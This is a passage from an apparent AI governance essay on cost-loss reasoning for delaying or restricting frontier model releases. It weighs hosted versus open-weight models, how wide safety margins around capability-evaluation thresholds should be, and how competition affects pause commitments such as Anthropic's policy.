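The cost-loss ratio also depends on whether the developer hosts the model or publishes its weights. Suppose delaying a model's release by six months for better tests would forgo 6 units of benefit. If a dangerous hosted model would do 60 units of harm before a retest caught it, waiting is worthwhile when the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 10%. If the developer published the weights, it couldn't correct the mistake. If a dangerous model would then do 200 units of harm over its lifetime, waiting is worthwhile above a 3% chance.

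Hosting is only partly reversible. A developer can't undo a break-in that has happened or recall an attack program that a customer has saved. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believed in 2024 that determined states could steal leading developers' weights. A developer with weak security should therefore use a wider margin for a hosted model, between the 6-month and 3-year figures.

### How wide the margin should be

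Barnett and Thiergart argue that safety buffers rest on poorly supported assumptions. A buffer usually relies on the expectation that a model will show some milder ability, which serves as a warning sign, before it acquires the dangerous one. The gap between the two may be smaller than expected, or both abilities may appear together. A single new elicitation method could improve both, so a retest would detect the warning sign and the dangerous ability at the same time.

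This is a serious problem for the 36-minute trigger, because the bell curve behind it makes a tenfold error in the horizon very unlikely. A bell curve fitted to ordinary retests would miss revisions like GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% on memory flaws. For Barnett and Thiergart, a failed evaluation is the latest point at which someone must act, and waiting for one may be too late.

Wide margins cause false alarms. A 10% rule would restrict many harmless models, and some of the gains it guards against may never arrive. A standard correction for a larger budget would also be too large for a model like GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR had already tested with a very generous budget. If thorough tests get the same margin as hasty ones, developers have less reason to test thoroughly. The margin should shrink as the evaluation improves, as it does in the worked example.

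Critics can also fairly say that a score above a threshold isn't itself harm. An attacker still needs access to the model, a reason to use it and a target with weak defences. Defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws first, as OpenAI says it hopes they will with Astra. If a restriction leaves hospitals with software flaws that they would otherwise have fixed, the resulting damage belongs in $C$.

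These points are good reasons to calculate $C$ and $L$ carefully, but not to ignore the error in the forecast. Two people who agree that a model has a 20% chance of crossing the threshold can still disagree about restricting it because one puts $C/L$ at 5% and the other at 40%. More testing won't settle their disagreement about $C/L$, but it may move the forecast below 5% or above 40%, where they would make the same decision.

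Regulators also have to avoid counting the same uncertainty twice. Suppose a regulator believes that serious danger begins at 16 hours but sets the threshold at 8 because launch scores are often too low. Applying the 36-minute trigger to the 8-hour threshold would add a second margin for the same problem. It is better to set the threshold where the danger begins and account for all the measurement error in the forecast.

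Competition can also make $L$ smaller, because one company's pause avoids much less harm if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has promised delays only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong safeguards. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones may set the pace.

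The policy leaves Anthropic free to pause in other cases, and the company has since done so. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

The argument about rivals may be correct for each developer and still lead to a bad result for everyone, because every developer can use it to justify going ahead. The argument is much weaker for a regulator whose rules bind all the leading developers. If they must all take the same precaution, a rival can't cancel its benefit, so the regulator can use the full value of $L$. The same forecast can therefore justify legally requiring a precaution that no developer would find worthwhile alone.
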